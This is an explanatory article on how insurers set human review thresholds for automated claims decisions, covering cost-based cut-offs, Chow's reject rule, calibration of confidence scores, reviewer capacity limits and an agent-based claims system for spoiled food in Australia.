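# Human review thresholds for AI-driven insurance claims decisions

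## How an insurance claim is decided and where AI takes part

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss under a policy. Traditionally, a person called an adjuster investigates the claim and decides, within set limits of authority, whether the policy obliges the insurer to pay and how much. Insurers now use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), for parts of this work. Some claims go from report to payment with no person taking part in the decision, which the industry calls straight-through processing.

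An insurer that settles claims this way needs a routing rule, a set of tests that determines which claims the system may settle, which go to a person, and which person reviews them. Some of the tests are numerical thresholds. A value limit is the largest amount the system may pay without a person's approval. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right, and the insurer can send any claim that scores below a set minimum to a person. A referral trigger is any fact or score that sends a claim to a person.

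Insurers limit human adjusters' authority in much the same way. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, new adjusters handle small claims under supervision and get larger, more complex ones as they learn.

### One small property claim

Suppose a washing-machine hose breaks while the owners of a house are at work, and the water ruins the kitchen floor. The owners report the damage to their insurer, a step called notice of loss. The insurer may also ask for a "proof of loss", which the California Department of Insurance's *Residential Property Claims Guide* describes as a formal statement that helps the insurer work out its liability. In Texas, an insurer has 15 business days to acknowledge the claim, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Insurance companies must meet deadlines to respond to Texas claims* (2025).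 Once the insurer has the information it needs, it has another 15 business days to accept or reject the claim, though it can extend that second deadline.

The adjuster first checks coverage: whether the policy was in force on the day of the loss, whether it insures this house, and whether it covers this kind of damage. Much of this is looking things up.

Determining the cause of the damage takes more judgment. Home policies cover sudden and accidental water damage, such as from a broken washer hose, but usually exclude gradual leaks and seepage, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Unexpected indoor waterfall?* (2026). The adjuster must therefore decide whether the hose burst on Tuesday or had dripped for a year, and a photograph of a wet floor may be consistent with either. The adjuster also considers liability, meaning who is legally responsible for the loss. If a plumber fitted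 the hose badly, the insurer can pay the owners and then try to recover the money from the plumber, a process called subrogation. If the water also ran into a neighbor's home, the adjuster must decide whether the owners are liable for that damage too.

The next step is to calculate the payment. Suppose a new floor costs $4,000, the old one had lost $1,200 in value to age and wear, and the policy has a $1,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the owners pay themselves. A policy that covers replacement cost pays $4,000 − $1,000 = $3,000. A policy that covers actual cash value also subtracts the $1,200 in depreciation and pays $1,800. The Texas Department of Insurance does the same calculation for a ten-year-old roof and gets $8,000 for replacement cost and $5,000 for actual cash value. A clerk or program that misreads one field of the policy record can therefore get the payment badly wrong,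 even if the repair estimate is accurate.

The adjuster also looks for signs of fraud, such as a staged loss or an inflated bill. A suspicious claim goes to the insurer's special investigation unit, which may interview people or watch the claimant covertly.

Finally, the insurer pays or denies the claim. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the adjuster writes a report, a claims examiner reviews it, and once the examiner approves, the adjuster negotiates and settles with the policyholder. A denial, a partial denial or a reduced payment is an adverse decision. A payment may not close the claim, and the California Department of Insurance tells homeowners that the first check is often an advance.

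### How health claims differ

Health insurers often decide whether to cover care before the patient receives it, a process called prior authorization. They also review care while the patient is receiving it (concurrent review) and afterwards, when the bill arrives (retrospective review), according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from the health policy organization KFF.

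Many health insurance decisions depend on medical necessity, which means whether the particular patient clinically needed the care. Reviews that apply this test are called utilization review, and they are the main target of the state laws that restrict AI in health claims. Other decisions are administrative, such as whether a plan excludes a treatment altogether, which depends on the contract and may take no clinical judgment. After care, an examiner at the insurer checks whether the costs are reasonable for the diagnosis, then authorizes payment, denies the claim or refers it to an investigator.

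The timing of a decision affects how much harm a mistake can do. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for the kitchen floor can correct the mistake by paying later, but a wrong refusal of prior authorization can mean that the patient gets the treatment late or never.

### The tools, and which of them decide

The oldest tools are fixed rules that programmers write in full, with nothing learned from data. A rule might pay a claim if the policy was in force, the loss is of a listed type and the bill is under a set sum. Such rules are well suited to making the final decision, and KFF notes that decision trees of this kind have long generated approvals in health insurance. They can also generate denials. The US Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator had automatically denied claims in bulk without individually evaluating medical necessity. The allegations did not necessarily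 involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the affected patients.

Document extraction turns an invoice, a recording or a medical report into data that other software can use. It only prepares a decision, but its mistakes carry through to every later step. Insurers also use much of the newest technology for this kind of work. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed insurers on generative AI, which produces text and images, and classed 64% of the reported uses as back-end tools such as data extraction and drafting (EIOPA, 2026).

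Photo-based estimating software calculates repair costs from pictures of damage. Models trained on past claims produce predictive scores that estimate things such as how complex a claim will become, whether it will end in a lawsuit, whether subrogation is worth trying, or how closely the claim resembles known fraud. These scores do not set the amount the insurer owes, but they are an important part of the decision if they determine whether an adjuster ever opens the file.

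Language-model agents are the newest kind. An agent uses a large language model, which reads and writes text, to carry out a series of steps, such as reading the file, looking up the policy, asking the owners for a missing invoice and drafting a decision. It could prepare a decision or make it, depending on what the insurer lets it do. Only 84 of the 957 uses reported in EIOPA's survey were agents, most of them at an early stage, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Insurers expected wider use in claims within three to five years.

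Except with extraction tools, whether a person decides depends on where the tool's output goes, not on the type of tool. Suppose the photo software prices the floor at $4,000. If an adjuster reads that figure alongside the plumber's report, the software has prepared a decision for the adjuster to make. If the payment system subtracts the deductible and transfers the rest without anyone reviewing it, the software has in effect made the decision.

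Preparation also shapes the result, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common standards, has been building a tool for examining insurers' AI systems. A life insurers' trade group wanted the tool to leave out algorithms that make no autonomous decisions. The regulators declined because such algorithms still influence the people who decide, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026).

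### Four errors

Claims decisions go wrong in four main ways, and adjusters made all four kinds of mistake long before insurers had AI. When software is used, a faulty rule repeats the same mistake on every claim that meets its conditions.

The insurer may pay too much on a claim or pay one it does not owe. It bears the cost, though it can pass some of it on to other policyholders through higher premiums. Almost nobody outside the company has a reason to report the error. If the owners of the flooded kitchen receive $3,000 when their policy entitled them to $1,800, they may not know they were overpaid. The insurer has to look for these errors itself, for example by having people fully review a random audit sample of automatically settled claims.

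Underpaid claimants will notice the shortfall only if they have some independent idea of the right figure. The Texas Department of Insurance's *What if my insurance isn't paying enough?* advises homeowners who disagree with an estimate to explain why and to send support, such as a contractor's estimate. That takes time and some confidence, and many people would presumably not bother over $200. Others may find out only after they have settled. The California Department of Insurance warns claimants to be wary of early offers that an insurer presents as a full settlement and that require them to give up further claims.

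A wrongful denial is easier to see because the claimant knows that the insurer refused, but the claimant usually has to contest the refusal to find out whether it was wrong. People with private health coverage can appeal to the insurer and then to an independent outside reviewer. Some patients have also brought class actions over algorithms in claims denials, arguing that the insurers failed to assess them individually. KFF reported that those cases were still pending as of May 2026.

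Wrongful suspicion of fraud is probably the hardest error to detect. An honest claimant faces delay, repeated questions and sometimes surveillance, and may never learn that a fraud score triggered them. If the investigation finds nothing and the insurer pays, the file looks like a routine check, and if the claimant gives up, it may look like prevented fraud. An auditor can use the invoice and the policy to work out what the insurer should have paid for a floor, but has much less evidence when an honest person has abandoned a claim.

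These differences distort what an insurer learns from complaints. An automated path that only pays claims will draw few complaints, mostly about underpayment, so a low complaint rate is weak evidence that it pays the right amounts.

### How many insurers use AI, and for what

NAIC has surveyed US insurers one line of business at a time. Its topic page *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in April 2026, collects the main results.

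| Line of insurance | Report issued | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% |

The last column is a broad measure because it includes insurers that only planned to look into AI. Counting only current use, NAIC (2025) reported that 84% of the 93 health insurers were using AI in some capacity when they responded, between November 2024 and January 2025. The figures are also not strictly comparable across lines of insurance. Humphreys (2025) notes in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the health and life surveys counted generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method, while the auto and home surveys excluded them.

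Neither these percentages nor the narrower figures for claims work measure how many claims an insurer decides without a person. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), 70% of auto insurers reported using AI in claims. Among home insurers, the share was 54%. Home insurers used it mostly for preparatory work. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, counted 44 companies using models for triage, 44 for subrogation and 36 for assessing images of damage. Only two used a model to determine the settlement amount, and a couple more were researching models that would approve or deny claims. Auto insurers had gone further, and 50 of them, about a quarter of those responding, used AI in determining the settlement amount. Cars and their parts are more standardized than houses, which may explain some of the gap.

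Among companies selling individual health plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, but only nine were doing so to deny them. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) gives these figures as 68% and 12%. Humphreys counted 29 companies using AI to automatically decide claims that show no sign of fraud, including those only exploring it.

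The auto and home results are old for this technology, and the auto report came out within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. A newer EIOPA survey found that 65% of 347 insurers in 25 European countries had implemented generative AI, though most applications were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The most direct evidence on autonomy covers all of UK finance, not just insurance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. That share may well have risen since. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) says the results of a 2026 edition are due by the end of the year.

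## How a routing rule sorts claims and where its cut-offs come from

A routing rule works as a series of tests, and a claim has to pass all of them before the system may settle it. Insurers choose their own tests. For a home insurer, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Permitted claim type. The insurer lists the kinds of loss that the system may settle, such as burst hoses and broken windows. A house fire is not on the list and goes to an adjuster.
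2. Complete data. The file must contain everything the decision depends on, including the policy record, the date and cause of the loss, and a repair invoice.
3. Absolute exclusions. Certain facts send a claim to a person whatever its scores, for example an injury or a letter from a lawyer.
4. Value limit. The sum at stake must be within the limit.
5. Confidence score. The score must reach a set minimum.
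6. Fraud score. The claim must not resemble known fraud too closely.
7. Proposed outcome. The system may pay what the policy covers in full, less the deductible. If it proposes an adverse decision, a person decides.

The absolute exclusions limit what the software may handle. They are unrelated to the exclusions in an insurance policy, which list losses the insurer does not cover.

When a claim is missing data, the best step is often to ask the owners for the invoice rather than send the claim straight to an adjuster. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), a paper on vehicle cybersecurity, describes a system that confirms some matches automatically, sends others to an analyst, and puts those that lack evidence in a separate category until more arrives.

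The insurer should compare the value limit with both the amount the owners claimed and the amount the system calculated. Otherwise, a system that misreads a $9,000 invoice as $900 would put the claim under the limit.

Finally, the rule needs a default for when a fault occurs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that software reading invoices, bank statements and similar documents should "fail closed", meaning that any fault stops automatic processing and sends the document to review or quarantine. Faults include a timeout, missing evidence for an important field, and figures that do not add up.

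### Why exclusions come before scores

If every test can stop a claim on its own, the order of the tests does not change which claims the system pays. A claim that involves an injury fails whether the injury test comes third or last. The order matters mainly because it keeps the exclusions out of the scores.

Lonkar proves that in any weighted average of several measures, a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Suppose a score gives 10% of its weight to reading the amount correctly and 90% to everything else. A system that always gets the amount wrong but is otherwise perfect scores 90, while one that earns 85 on every measure scores 85. The first system ranks higher, though nobody could use it to pay claims. Lonkar's solution is a set of gates, each with a maximum error rate, that a system must pass regardless of its average.

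*Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a system for insurance underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), not claims. The system combines three confidence measures, weighted 40%, 35% and 25%, and refers a case to a person if the total is below 0.80. Governance has the smallest weight, so a case with perfect scores on the other two measures needs only 0.2 out of 1 on governance to reach 0.80. The system also checks ten compliance rules separately. A designer who wants one fact to be decisive should put it in a separate check like this.

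Confidence scores are least reliable on unusual claims. A score of 98% means, at best, that the system was usually right on similar past claims. If hardly any of those claims involved an injury, the score is a poor guide to a claim that does.

The order of the tests also affects what happens after a claim leaves the automatic path. The first test a claim fails can determine who receives it. For example, an injury claim goes to a liability adjuster, and a claim with a high fraud score goes to the special investigation unit. In *Governing the Edge*, the underwriter receives a standard package with the rule that applied, the evidence and a recommended action. If an exclusion stops a claim before the system scores it, the adjuster doesn't see a reassuring score of 98% that might encourage automation bias.

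### Three invented claims

Suppose an insurer permits automatic settlement of burst-hose claims up to $1,500, with a confidence score of at least 95% and a fraud score of no more than 30 out of 100. These figures are invented, as are the claims. (The next section gives insurers' actual value limits.)

In the first house, a hose bursts and ruins a laminate floor. The owner sends photographs and an invoice, and the system calculates a payment of $1,400. The file is complete and contains nothing on the exclusion list. The confidence score is 97%, the fraud score is 12, and the system proposes to pay in full. The claim passes every test, so the insurer pays without an adjuster opening the file.

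The second claim is for only $900, and its paperwork is just as good. But the owner mentions that a guest slipped on the wet floor and hurt a wrist. The exclusions test therefore sends the claim to a liability adjuster, and the system never calculates its scores. The floor may be the simplest of the three to price, but the guest could bring a claim for far more than $900.

The third claim is for $1,100 and passes the tests for type, data, exclusions and value. The photographs show dark stains along the skirting board, and the system concludes with 96% confidence that the hose had dripped for months, which the policy does not cover. The fraud score is 15. The system could have paid the claim automatically at that confidence level, but an adjuster decides this one because the system proposes a denial.

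### Calculating the cut-off

The insurer in this example could have required 90% confidence or 99%. A simple comparison of costs shows how to choose.

Let *p* be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, and *L* the loss if it is. A review costs *C*. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let *r* be the chance that the decision is still wrong after review. If the insurer lets the automatic decision stand, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it pays for a review, its expected loss is *C* + *r* × *L*. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

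(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *C*.

Lonkar proves the same result in slightly different notation. Suppose a review costs $50, the system is wrong 5% of the time, and 2% of decisions are still wrong after review. Review then prevents an error in 3% of claims, and it pays for itself when 0.03 × *L* exceeds $50, which means a loss *L* of more than about $1,667.

For an overpayment, *L* is the amount overpaid, which may be much less than the claim. In the kitchen-floor example from the previous section, an insurer that paid replacement cost when the policy promised only actual cash value would lose $1,200. At these error rates, that loss is too small to justify a $50 review.

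A wrongful denial can do more harm than the sum at stake. The owners may live with a ruined floor, borrow money to replace it, or spend weeks on an appeal. If the harm is ten times the sum the insurer refused to pay, a claim of about $167 is enough to reach the break-even loss, which is still $1,667. The multiplier of ten is only an illustration. An insurer that counted only its own costs would choose a much smaller one, and the same formula would then justify many more automatic denials.

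The formula also gives a minimum confidence score. Rearranged, it sends a claim to a person when *p* is greater than *r* + *C*/*L*. With the same $50 review and 2% residual error, the cut-offs are:

| Loss from an error | Send to a person if the chance of error exceeds | Minimum confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 12% | 88% |
| $1,000 | 7% | 93% |
| $1,667 | 5% | 95% |
| $10,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
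| $50,000 | 2.1% | 97.9% |

A single confidence minimum for all claims is therefore too strict for small losses and too lax for large ones. An insurer that wants to keep one minimum can pair it with a value limit, as in the invented rule above, where 95% confidence is enough for any loss up to $1,667.

The last column never goes above 98%, however large the loss. If reviewers leave 2% of decisions wrong, the formula shows no benefit in reviewing a claim on which the system is wrong only 1% of the time, even if the claim is for $1 million. Few insurers would accept that, for good reasons. The estimate of *p* may be wrong, especially for large and rare claims, and one very large loss can hurt a company more than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

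Treating *r* as fixed is also a simplification. If reviewers miss 40% of the system's errors and introduce none of their own, *r* is still 2% when the system is wrong 5% of the time, but it falls to 0.8% when the system is wrong 2% of the time. In the second case, review pays for itself once the loss exceeds about $4,167, whereas with *r* fixed at 2% it never would.

### When review is no better than the system

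If *r* equals *p*, review prevents no errors on balance, so no loss is large enough to justify its cost. If *r* is greater than *p*, review makes decisions worse, and the formula yields automation at any value.

An insurer should be slow to follow that advice. It first has to measure *r* on the claims it refers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tend to be the hard ones. Reviewers can therefore have a high error rate and still do better than the system would have done on the same claims. Comparing the reviewers' error rate on hard claims with the system's rate on easy ones would make review look worse than it is.

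Second, the formula compares only two options, and both may be bad. If the system and the reviewers each get 5% of denials wrong, skipping review saves $50 a claim but leaves one denial in 20 wrong. The insurer could instead improve the review, for example by giving adjusters more time or the original documents. A later section covers how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

### Chow's rule

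The calculation is much older than AI claims handling. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for character recognition, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to classify something. Researchers call declining to classify a case the "reject option", where "reject" means leaving the case undecided rather than denying a claim.

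*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's cut-off to a ratio of costs:

(cost of referring − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right).

In the insurance example, a correct decision costs nothing, an error costs *L*, and referring the claim costs *C* + *r* × *L*. The ratio is then *r* + *C*/*L*, the same cut-off as before. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the referral cost can differ from case to case. This suits insurance, where an adjuster may need ten minutes for a broken window and a site visit for a collapsed ceiling.

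This calculation leaves out the deterrent effect of fraud referrals. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal auditing with scoring*, modeled an insurer's decision to send suspicious claims to a special investigation unit and fitted the model to data from a large European insurer. They found that the insurer should investigate some claims even when it expects to spend more than it recovers, because the prospect of investigation deters other people from filing false claims.

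### Accept, review or reject

In the design described so far, the system proposes a decision and the confidence score estimates whether that decision is right. Another common design applies two thresholds to the probability that the claim is valid. The system pays claims above the upper threshold, rejects claims below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. If a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, Chow's rule puts the thresholds at 80% and 20%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows.

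Muric and Minton (2026) simulated this policy in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. They generated 10,000 cases at a time, with probability scores drawn from one of three artificial distributions, and ran each of 900 pairs of thresholds 100 times. They measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted cases that are truly positive with the share of truly positive cases that the process finds.

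In the distribution with equal numbers of high and low scores, the best F1 score was about 0.93 when people reviewed no more than 20% of cases. Reviewing more cases raised the score further, but by less and less. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) reports that Chow had found a similar pattern in theory, with the first referrals removing the most error and later ones removing less. One would expect this if the most doubtful cases go to people first.

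Muric and Minton also applied their method to a real system that decides whether two database records refer to the same thing. They estimated an F1 score above 0.985, with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the score from the system's own probabilities, assuming those were accurate. They also assumed that human reviewers never make mistakes, which sets *r* at zero and makes review look as useful as possible.

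If the only aim is to get as many cases right as possible, the best cases to review are those with probabilities closest to 50%, so the two thresholds lie equally far above and below it. This treats a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection as equally bad, which they are not in insurance claims.

On a $1,000 claim, again with a $50 review and 2% residual error, the insurer loses $1,000 if it pays wrongly, so it can pay automatically if the chance of error is no more than 7%. If a wrongful denial does $10,000 of harm, the insurer can deny automatically only if the chance of error is no more than 2.5%. The upper threshold is therefore a 93% probability that the claim is valid, and the lower threshold is 2.5%. A symmetrical policy would put the lower threshold at 7%. It would deny every claim with a 5% chance of being valid, and one in 20 of those denials would be wrong.

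The reject end has two further problems. First, a low probability may only mean that the file contains little evidence. A blurred photograph of a wet floor does not show whether the hose burst suddenly or leaked slowly, so the sensible response is to ask for a better photograph. Second, a wrongful denial may come to light only if the claimant contests it, so the insurer may underestimate *p* for the decisions where a mistake does the most harm.

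Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a stricter arrangement for financial transactions, which a system can approve, send to an analyst or block. Approvals and blocks have separate error limits. The system may automate decisions for a range of scores only if people have recently checked a random sample of cases in that range and the results support an error rate within the limit. Analysts handle all other cases. If the approve and block ranges overlap, the system keeps automatic approval and turns off automatic blocking.

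Deng tested this on three financial-crime datasets with simulated audits, assuming that error rates had not changed since the audits. The system automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases, but analysts still reviewed 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% because they also had to do the random checks.

For claims, the simplest solution is to have no lower threshold. The system can either pay a claim or refer it, so a low score only sends the claim to a person. The last test in the invented rule has this effect. A later section covers further legal and practical reasons for leaving denials to people.

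### Calibration

All of these calculations need a value for *p*, and the system's confidence score is only an estimate of it. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, among claims that score 95%, about 95% of the decisions should be correct.

If confidence scores are too high, the rule can skip reviews that are worth their cost. The table above allows automatic payment of a $1,000 claim at 93% confidence. Suppose a claim of that size scores 97%, but the system is right on only 90% of claims with that score. The claim is paid without review, although at the true error rate of 10%, a $50 review would have reduced the expected loss by $80.

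Chow's rule has the same weakness, since it is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. When estimates contain errors, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommends a separate threshold for each class of data. An insurer could likewise check calibration and set cut-offs separately for water damage, theft and broken windows. A score that is accurate on average may be too high for one type of claim and too low for another.

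A routing rule needs scores that are not only calibrated but also higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, a property called resolution. Suppose a system gets 81% of its decisions right and scores every one of them 81%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they are useless for routing because they do not separate the right decisions from the wrong ones.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that a score can do well on calibration and badly on resolution. They had a small open language model answer 10,705 test questions, about 98% of which asked for information in an accompanying passage. The model answered 81% correctly. They compared eight ways of estimating whether each answer was right.

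The best method was a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after it has answered. The researchers trained it on about 75,000 answers that they had already graded. In two other methods, the model rated its own answer, either by stating a confidence score along with it or by grading it in a separate step. A fourth method used the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. For each method, the researchers calculated how many answers the system could release without review while still meeting an accuracy target.

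| Method | Automated at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Separate grading by the same model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model's stated confidence was useless at all three targets, even though its average calibration error was among the lowest of the eight methods. The stated confidence took only eight values across the whole test, and most were close to the model's overall accuracy. The classifier's calibration error was about three times as large, but a standard mathematical adjustment almost eliminated it. No such adjustment can improve the order in which a score ranks the answers. An insurer should therefore ask a vendor how well the scores separate right decisions from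 wrong ones, as well as whether they are calibrated.

The classifier also made review more productive. With a 95% target, 43% of the answers it sent to people were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. But it did much worse on six sets of questions it had not seen in training. At the 95% target it could automate only 20.7% of those answers, even after the researchers chose a new threshold for them. The language model was also less accurate on the new questions, so the classifier was not the only cause. An insurer could face a similar drop when it extends a system to a new region or type of policy.

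Alves and Vermeersch used one small model to answer short questions, and larger models may judge their own work better. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agent systems, including several from leading developers, on 750 audits of patient records. One task was to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A case went to review if the agent's stated confidence fell below a threshold. Stated confidence was somewhat useful here, as wrong answers tended to score lower. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a 76% target for the agent and reviewers together, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6% of cases to review and GPT-5.4 39.2%.

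Coarse scores were still a problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used only five different confidence values. The only way to meet the requirement was to send every case to review. A 76% target is also far too low for paying claims, and these figures cannot show what a much higher target would require. The researchers did not employ reviewers but assumed that review gets 90% of cases right, so no policy in the study could exceed 90% accuracy.

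### Stricter targets and fewer automatic decisions

The best method in the table above automated 85.5% of answers at 90% accuracy and 38.2% at 97%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports a steeper fall in automation as accuracy rises, using hospital records to illustrate how an insurer might sort prior authorization requests. At the loosest of four thresholds, the system handled 23% of cases automatically and was right on 64% of them. At the stricter thresholds, it handled 8% at 86% accuracy, 3% at 93%, and 0.9% at 98.6%. This model was right on only 35% of all cases, so a better one would automate more at each level of accuracy. Still, an insurer learns little from a vendor's claim that its system automates most of the work unless it also knows how accurate the automated decisions are.

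The insurer also needs to choose its threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, because a threshold that looks best on a particular sample does so partly by luck. Alves and Vermeersch set one of their weaker methods to reach 97% accuracy, but it reached 94.2% on answers not used in setting it, so its error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of their cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and fixed it before looking at the other half. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the policies passed the test on the second half, compared with only 46% without the five-point margin. One system, GLM-5.2, seemed to need the least review, at 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability was just above the 76% target, but it failed because the lower end of its statistical range was 72.5%.

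None of this research tested insurance adjusters. Muric and Minton assumed perfect reviewers, Alves and Vermeersch did not measure what happened after an answer went to review, and Lonkar's paper is entirely theoretical. An insurer can use their methods, but it has to measure *p* and *r* on its own claims.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and its adjusters can review 300. If the routing rule refers 400, the queue grows by 100 claims a day. A manager could stop the growth by lowering the minimum confidence score from 95% to 90%.

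If the scores are calibrated, each claim released in this way has a 5% to 10% chance of a wrong decision, so releasing 100 a day adds between five and ten automatic errors. A longer queue does not make the system more accurate on these claims or its errors less harmful. These are the borderline cases, and *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns insurers to watch for this kind of inappropriate automation. The timing is probably bad as well, because queues grow after storms and floods, which also bring unusual claims on which the system may be less accurate than usual.

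Lonkar treats the number of available reviewers as a limit that the threshold must satisfy, along with the insurer's limits on errors. If no threshold satisfies all of them, the system is not fit to make these decisions alone. The insurer must then find more reviewers or a better system, and may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

The best opposing argument comes from *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), which studies a language model that can refer questions to a limited group of experts and penalizes delay. Each referral delays the cases behind it, so the best threshold in the paper's model depends on the length of the queue. In simulations with medical questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when the experts were slow and none when they kept up.

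Delay leaves a family without a usable kitchen floor for longer, and the insurer may miss a legal deadline. But the model assigns a known penalty to every error and sets no maximum error rate. When its queue is full, it accepts every answer, however doubtful. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but an insurer cannot let the software decide every new claim whenever the queue is full.

An insurer can allow for delay without letting managers change cut-offs at their own discretion. If each review holds up other claimants at a cost of $30, the full cost of a review is $80, and the break-even loss rises from $1,667 to about $2,667. The insurer can calculate this figure in advance, test the looser cut-off on past claims, and write down when it applies. It should do this only for payments, where the insurer itself bears the cost of most errors. For claims that may be wrongly denied, a faster decision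 doesn't help the claimant, so the insurer should deal with delay by adding adjusters, extending hours and putting the most urgent cases first.

Loosening a cut-off also reduces what the insurer can learn. Saketos and colleagues note that a system gets feedback on its accuracy only from the cases it sends to experts. If it overestimates its accuracy on some group of cases, it stops referring them, and the insurer loses the evidence needed to correct the mistake. Similarly, an insurer that lowered its minimum from 95% to 90% would no longer see adjusters' decisions on claims that score between the two, except for any that turned up in its audit sample.

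## Which claims can be paid without a person

A routing rule starts with a list of claim types that the system may settle, and the insurer has to decide what goes on it. A claim type is a good candidate for automatic payment if it meets six conditions:

1. The sum is small. One mistake then costs little, and a value limit enforces the condition.
2. The decision depends on few facts. If a system gets each fact right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets three facts all right in 97% of claims, but twelve facts in only 89%.
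3. Outside data can confirm the facts. A weather record does not come from the claimant, whereas a photograph usually does, and a later section covers faked evidence in small claims.
4. The policy wording is narrow. A clause that pays up to a fixed sum for food that spoils in a power cut needs little interpretation. A clause that excludes "gradual" damage needs a lot.
5. The insurer can reverse a mistake. It can top up an underpayment later, as long as it did not make the customer give up further claims in exchange for the money. Overpayments are harder to recover, but that loss falls on the insurer.
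6. The insurer has measured the system's accuracy on this type of claim. An overall figure can hide a weak spot. If 95% of claims are for broken windows and the system gets 99% of those right, its overall accuracy is nearly 98% even if it gets only 70% of the remaining claims right.

A claim type that fails a condition may pass if the insurer defines it more narrowly. The burst hose from the earlier examples is borderline because photographs often cannot rule out a slow leak, so the insurer could limit automatic payment to claims in which a plumber's report identifies the broken hose.

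### Why a small sum is not enough

The value limit is the easiest condition to apply. An insurer could reasonably use it alone, paying every claim under $500 and accepting the occasional mistake, if the mistakes were unrelated, but software mistakes often share a cause.

A pricing error at Lemonade, a US insurer that sells home, car and pet policies online, shows how many policies a single mistake in a formula can affect. In 2023, the company used one wrong number in its premium formula when it renewed renters' policies in Pennsylvania. According to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Examination Report of Lemonade Insurance Company* (2025), the mistake affected 9,997 policies and came to $198,070, or about $20 a policy. The same wrong number also affected 16,757 policies in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Lemonade has since repaid the customers.

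Hardly any of the customers who overpaid for their policies seem to have noticed. Lemonade identified 31 consumer complaints for 2023, none of them about price. The department classed 24 as related to claims and seven as related to agents' conduct. A claimant whom an insurer underpays by $20 is probably just as unlikely to complain as a customer who overpaid for a policy.

The cost formula in the previous section correctly rules out a $50 review to catch a $20 error on a single claim. But 10,000 errors of $20 cost $200,000, and if they have one cause, the insurer needs to find it only once. The Pennsylvania error probably affected about two in five of the 24,538 renewals that examiners counted in the category where they reported it. A person who recalculated the premium on ten random files would almost certainly have found it.

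A small sum is a good reason not to review every claim, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole category unchecked, because the total loss from a mistake depends on how many claims share it.

### Spoiled food in Australia

The German insurer Allianz chose a very simple type of claim for its first claims-handling system built from AI agents. Project Nemo, which it launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils when bad weather cuts off the power. Each claim is small, but large numbers arrive after a storm, when adjusters are busy with damaged houses.

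In November 2025, Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* explained the process through an example. A storm leaves a customer called Laura without power for 20 hours, and she claims AUD 250 for the contents of her refrigerator. Seven agents then work on the claim:

- The planner agent starts the workflow.
- The cyber agent oversees data security.
- The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather.
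- The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim.
- The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
- The payout agent calculates the payment.
- The audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary of the other agents' decisions.

The summary goes to a person, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that person less than five minutes after Laura files it.

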